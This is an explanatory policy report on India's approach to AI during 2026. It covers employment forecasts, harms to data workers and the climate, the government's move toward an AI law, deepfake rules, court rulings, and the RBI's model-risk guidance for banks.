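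On 24 February, Nasscom put the industry's workforce growth for the financial year ending in March 2026 at about 135,000 people, according to *IT industry likely to hire 135,000 employees in FY26, projects Nasscom* (Kelkar, 2026). The Core reported that this was growth of only 2.3%, to about 5.95 million. The figures contradict the claim that AI was already shrinking the industry's workforce, but they are weak evidence about the next few years. Nambiar had acknowledged pressure on entry-level hiring and a widening gap between revenue growth and staff growth.

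Nasscom had also helped to produce a much less certain forecast. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), which the government think tank NITI Aayog wrote with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, said that India's technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or create up to 4 million by 2031, depending on choices made now. According to ThePrint's *It’s skill or sink, say panellists at AI Impact Summit* (2026), India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, also told the summit that AI's direction in India would depend on deliberate national choices. Neither view supports an assurance that jobs will grow whatever the government does.

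On 5 April, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), which represents IT employees, urged the government to introduce stronger safeguards and mandatory severance terms, according to PTI's *Companies must take responsibility NITES seeks policy intervention for safeguards* (2026). It also said that companies investing in AI should pay to retrain their existing staff.

In Padmanabhan's interview, published the next day, Nambiar did not mention NITES but said people should judge employment across the whole industry, which "continues to be a net employment generator". That does not address the demand for severance pay. An industry can hire more people than it dismisses and still leave a 50-year-old programmer without work, because the new jobs may need other skills or be in another city. Nambiar had been more cautious in his earlier interview with Ethiraj, where he expected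 "churn" among people doing mundane work and said it was not yet clear whether new jobs would outnumber lost ones.

### Data workers and the climate

At Nasscom's press conference on 24 February, reporters also raised AI's harm to people and the climate. According to LexisNexis' *AI's positives outweigh human and climate impact* (2026), a repost of a news report, Nambiar said that job creation should outweigh these harms. The only direct quotation on climate is from Nasscom's vice-chairperson, Srikanth Velamakanni, who weighed "the human condition improving" against AI's effects on the planet.

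An opinion article published four days earlier, The Week's *As India scales AI, who counts its carbon?* (2026), pointed to the immense amounts of electricity and water that data centres need and argued that climate policy is about limits. Jobs do not replace the water taken from a district's wells, and Nasscom would need figures for both the benefits and the environmental damage to show that the benefits are larger. The report of the press conference gives no figures for energy, water or emissions.

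Nambiar was asked about human costs after reports that women in rural India had suffered mental trauma from reviewing violent and sexual material to make AI safer. He accepted that "there are clearly issues around conditions of the labour", but said "the much larger part of the story" was employment on an unprecedented scale for people who could not otherwise have found work.

AFP's *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026) provides evidence for the benefit he described. It features Chandmani Kerketta, a 27-year-old in the eastern state of Jharkhand who tends crops by day and labels data at night. The government hopes this work will bring more women into employment. Labelling images for driverless cars is also very different from watching abuse.

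The harm to content moderators is just as concrete. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* describes a woman who works on her veranda, one of the few places with a mobile signal, and watches hours of pornographic material that software has flagged. In a Guardian report reposted in Stephens (2026), *‘In the end, you feel blank’*, the sociologist Milagros Miceli called content moderation dangerous work, "comparable to any lethal industry". The Guardian spoke to eight Indian companies that label data or moderate content, and only two said they provided psychological support.

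Nambiar's comparison does not justify leaving those conditions as they are, because the jobs do not depend on them. Two companies said they offered support, and both were still in business. His point that the workers had few alternatives is also a reason to improve the conditions, since people with few alternatives find it harder to refuse harmful work or demand better terms.

Responsibility is hard to assign because the work passes through several firms. BehanBox gives the example of a worker in Chittoor, in southern India, who labels data for a Hyderabad start-up whose client is a company in London. The arrangement has "no obvious site of accountability", and vendors push wages down by competing on labour costs. India could address much of this through labour law, which would fit Nasscom's preference for existing law, but officials would have to decide which of the firms must pay for care.

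They would also need to hear about the harm. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), found that non-disclosure agreements routinely prevent data workers from reporting harms or seeking a remedy. An incident database would miss those cases unless the law protected workers who reported them. Nasscom could act sooner by asking its members to fund psychological support and to exempt safety complaints from confidentiality clauses. At the press conference, Nambiar said only that responsible AI was among Nasscom's considerations.

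## April to December 2026: the government turns towards an AI law

On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. Ten months later, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) compared the two statements and noted that Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change. But officials had been giving reasons, of very uneven quality, since April.

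### From April's signals to December's delay

The Guidelines had recommended a coordinating group of ministries and regulators, and the government set one up in April as the AI Governance and Economic Group. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that, by the end of that month, senior officials expected the group to push for a "unified legal framework" for AI companies. The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. An official told Aryan that India had rules for internet companies but that AI posed different challenges, and that AI companies must comply with domestic law. However, they are already required to comply, and the remedy if they don't is to enforce existing law.

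In June, Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI in an interview that India might need a new legal framework because the IT Act predated the rapid emergence of AI (*India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw*, Rediff, 9 June 2026). Nadkarni (2026), in the IAPP column *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, thought the government might address AI in its long-delayed overhaul of the IT Act.

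The IT Act's age alone is a poor reason to replace it. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, told Parliament during its summer session that the Act is technology-neutral and already applies to AI. When the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as "intermediaries" and so share in the Act's protection from liability, Prasada replied that it depends on the service, its functions and the relevant provisions, as Nadkarni reported in August. Neither a company launching a chatbot nor someone the chatbot defames can tell from that answer whether the Act protects the company. This uncertainty is a better reason to change the law, although guidance or a short amendment might resolve it.

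S. Krishnan, the civil servant who heads MeitY, went further on 3 July. "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," he said, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said existing law had so far been adequate for deepfakes and other synthetic content. Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that Krishnan was concerned that the risks were evolving. On 9 July Krishnan said MeitY would start consulting and drafting.

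Later that month Krishnan said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now regulating access to some frontier models, as the most capable models are known. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) also quoted him as saying that the law must keep pace with the technology and that designing it would take time. The American change weakens the claim that regulating AI would leave India out of step with its competitors. It does not show that Indian law has a gap, and controlling access to frontier models is a different problem from governing the software that Indian banks and hospitals buy.

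On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported that the paper would form the basis for regulation, but that he thought a law alone could not regulate AI. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal rules with technical safeguards, and said industry would have to do most of the regulating. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he said he would "request the department" to produce a paper focused on safety, which suggests that officials had little of it ready when he set the deadline.

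By 23 October the deadline had changed to "coming weeks". Vaishnaw told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He also wanted human oversight across AI systems and asked the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

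The original 30-day deadline passed on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late, amid global concerns over AI and encryption. MeitY is not known to have published it since or set a new date.

New models would be a good reason to delay a statute, which Parliament cannot easily correct, but a weaker reason to delay a consultation paper, in which the ministry could ask the public how the law should treat the new models. Developers release models every few months, so a ministry that waits for the technology to settle may never publish. Still, the delay partly supports Debjani Ghosh's complaint in 2024 that nobody knew what to regulate because AI kept changing.

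### Deepfake rules and the courts

The government had already made binding rules on one kind of AI output. In February 2026 it amended the IT Rules, under the IT Act, to define "synthetically generated information". The definition covers audio and visual content created or altered with AI so that it appears real. It excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements, and educational or design work done in good faith. Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful synthetic content after a court or a competent authority flags it. The government has since proposed that labels on AI-generated video stay visible throughout.

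These rules are narrow and enforceable, as supporters of light-touch regulation recommend. Their weakness is that the three-hour deadline starts only when a court or an authority acts. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked a government minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to impropriety in a fuel programme. Nadkarni reported that the court asked why platforms had no effective process for removing clearly abusive material without people having to go to court. Most victims of deepfakes can't get lawyers into court as quickly as a minister can. The government could amend the rules again to speed up complaints from the people depicted.

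Courts also applied older law to AI. In April the Delhi High Court stopped defendants from using AI to exploit the name, image and voice of the film star Allu Arjun. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) said such rulings suggested that judges were growing comfortable handling AI harms under existing law. In July the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two tribunals that had relied on fake precedents generated by AI. It also told the Bar Council to form a committee on disciplining lawyers who cite such precedents.

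Copyright is a harder case. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief in its suit against OpenAI. The court provisionally found that an existing exception for fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's work to train its models. Copyright in AI training had been one of the few areas where Trilegal's three-part test pointed to a possible amendment. The ruling suggests that courts can decide such cases without an amendment, but Parliament may still want a different result for publishers.

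### A bank buys a lending model

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) moved faster than MeitY, which missed its deadline for a consultation paper. In early June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI, Nadkarni reported. On 24 June it published draft guidance on model risk, with a month for comments, and on 3 December it issued guidance on the subject, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The RBI's speed is good evidence for Nasscom's view that sector regulators can act sooner.

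RBI (2026) announced that the draft covered every model a regulated firm uses, including AI models and models bought from other companies. The December guidance kept two central requirements: a risk framework approved by the firm's board and independent validation of models from outside suppliers.

Suppose a bank buys a model from a start-up to decide who gets a personal loan, and the start-up built it on another company's language model. Under the June draft, the bank would have to rank the model by risk and manage it from selection to retirement. It would also have to test the model itself, whatever certificate the start-up offered. DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) describes what the contract must contain:

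- enough technical documentation for the bank to test the model
- audit rights for both the bank and the RBI
- arrangements for continuing the service or leaving the supplier

If the start-up withheld information, the bank would have to identify and reduce the resulting risks, for instance by restricting its use of the model. The bank would also need human oversight and a way to shut the model down immediately if it produced harmful or incorrect results, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

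The draft would also require banks to tell customers when AI drives a financial decision and to let them switch to human assistance on request (DSCI, 2026). RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) includes a section on consumer protection and complaints. These measures begin to address Nambiar's January warning about automated decisions without recourse, although human assistance helps a rejected applicant only if the bank employee can change the decision.

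The EU AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and divides the duties differently.

| Company | RBI's June 2026 draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Test the model independently; oversee it and be able to shut it down; tell customers about AI and offer human assistance | Follow the supplier's instructions; oversee the system and keep its logs; assess its effects on people's rights; inform applicants and explain decisions on request |
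| Start-up that sells the lending model | No direct duties, but the bank's contract must secure documents and audit rights | Reduce risks, check the data and document the system before sale; then monitor it and report serious incidents |
| Developer of the underlying language model | No direct duties | Give information to companies that build on the model; follow copyright rules |

The only European duties already in force are those on the language model's developer. The European approach is stricter about everyone except the bank, while the Indian draft is arguably stricter about the bank's own testing, because the bank could not rely on a supplier's certificate.

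The RBI supervises banks, so it cannot directly impose duties on a software company outside its remit. The start-up owes the bank whatever their contract requires, and the developer of the language model may have no contract with the bank. Neither the draft nor any existing Indian law is known to require a developer to test a lending model for bias before selling it. Developers also have no known general duty to report serious failures to a regulator or to warn their other customers. India's data protection act will take full effect on 13 May 2027, but a developer can still build a biased model from lawfully obtained data.

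This matters most when many banks use the same model. Suppose 20 banks buy one that underrates applicants with seasonal farm income. One bank's tests reveal the flaw, and it stops using the model for farmers. The other 19 will find out only if their own tests are good enough or somebody tells them, and a small cooperative bank may not have the staff for thorough tests. The RBI could alert every bank once it knew, but it doesn't regulate insurers or landlords who use the same model.

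The RBI has recognised part of this danger. In September its deputy governor, Rohit Jain, warned that reliance on the same cloud and AI suppliers could cause disruption or errors at many institutions at once (Laransh 2026, *RBI fintech risks*). Banks that share a supplier can all fail on the same day, even if each manages that supplier carefully.

### How industry responded

Nambiar is not known to have commented on the proposed law, and Nasscom is not known to have taken a public position on it. This is understandable, because MeitY has not published any text of the law.

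DSCI responded to the RBI's draft in a brief, where it called the guidance "unsparing" on third-party models and noted that the option of human assistance turns what many companies treat as an internal matter into a duty to customers. These comments are warnings to companies about the work ahead and do not amount to opposition.

Some people in the industry see a use for a law. Nadkarni, an executive at the IT company Persistent Systems, wrote that one might bring structure and clarity to India's growing collection of principles, institutions, sector requirements and court rulings, but that it would have to do so without slowing innovation. The government wants a law designed for India. According to IANS, it did not intend to copy either the EU's Act or the lighter approach the United States first took. One practical reason is that a test designed in Europe might never check how a model treats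 seasonal farm income.

The main worry is the cost to start-ups, as it was when they protested against MeitY's advisory in March 2024. If products must be tested before sale, a young company has to pay for testing before it has any revenue. But relying on sector regulators also has costs, since a start-up selling to 20 banks could face 20 rounds of testing and 20 sets of audit terms. One official test might be cheaper, but only if the RBI let banks rely on the result, and its draft told them to validate models regardless of any certificate.

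Vaishnaw also announced that the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only they will be able to bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. This could affect start-ups before any law does. The list uses the government's power as a customer, which Mohanty had recommended as a way to make companies keep voluntary commitments. It could improve safety if companies must show evidence of testing to get on it, but it will protect established companies from new competitors if the criteria favour size or past contracts.

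### Whether the government followed the light-touch rule

Nasscom's standard is that the government should look for gaps in existing law before it makes any horizontal law. By that standard, the government has started with the wrong step. In their reported remarks, Vaishnaw and Krishnan did not name a harm that existing law had failed to cover, and Krishnan said that existing law had been adequate so far. Neither cited results from the review of legal gaps that the Guidelines had called for.

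The change of course could still be reasonable. The Guidelines had allowed for a different answer if the risks were judged to be worse, and Vaishnaw's "threshold" is an argument of this kind. His argument also avoids the main problem with waiting for recorded incidents, which is that the first major failure of a shared AI supplier could hit dozens of banks. But the government has not published the new assessment, so nobody can judge whether the risks call for a broad law, a narrow one or better enforcement.

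The reversal does not refute the light-touch case either. The deepfake rules, the court rulings and the RBI's guidance all came while MeitY was still discussing a law, and Vaishnaw expects industry to do most of the regulating. If the eventual law leaves that work to voluntary commitments, it could be closer to Nasscom's position than the word "law" suggests.

The lending example is a stronger argument for legislation than those the officials gave. A narrow law could require developers of widely used models to test them, tell every customer about serious flaws and report major failures. This law would be horizontal, meaning it would apply across sectors, but it could be far smaller than the EU's Act. It would also meet Nasscom's test, because guidance to banks cannot create legal duties for companies that the RBI does not supervise.
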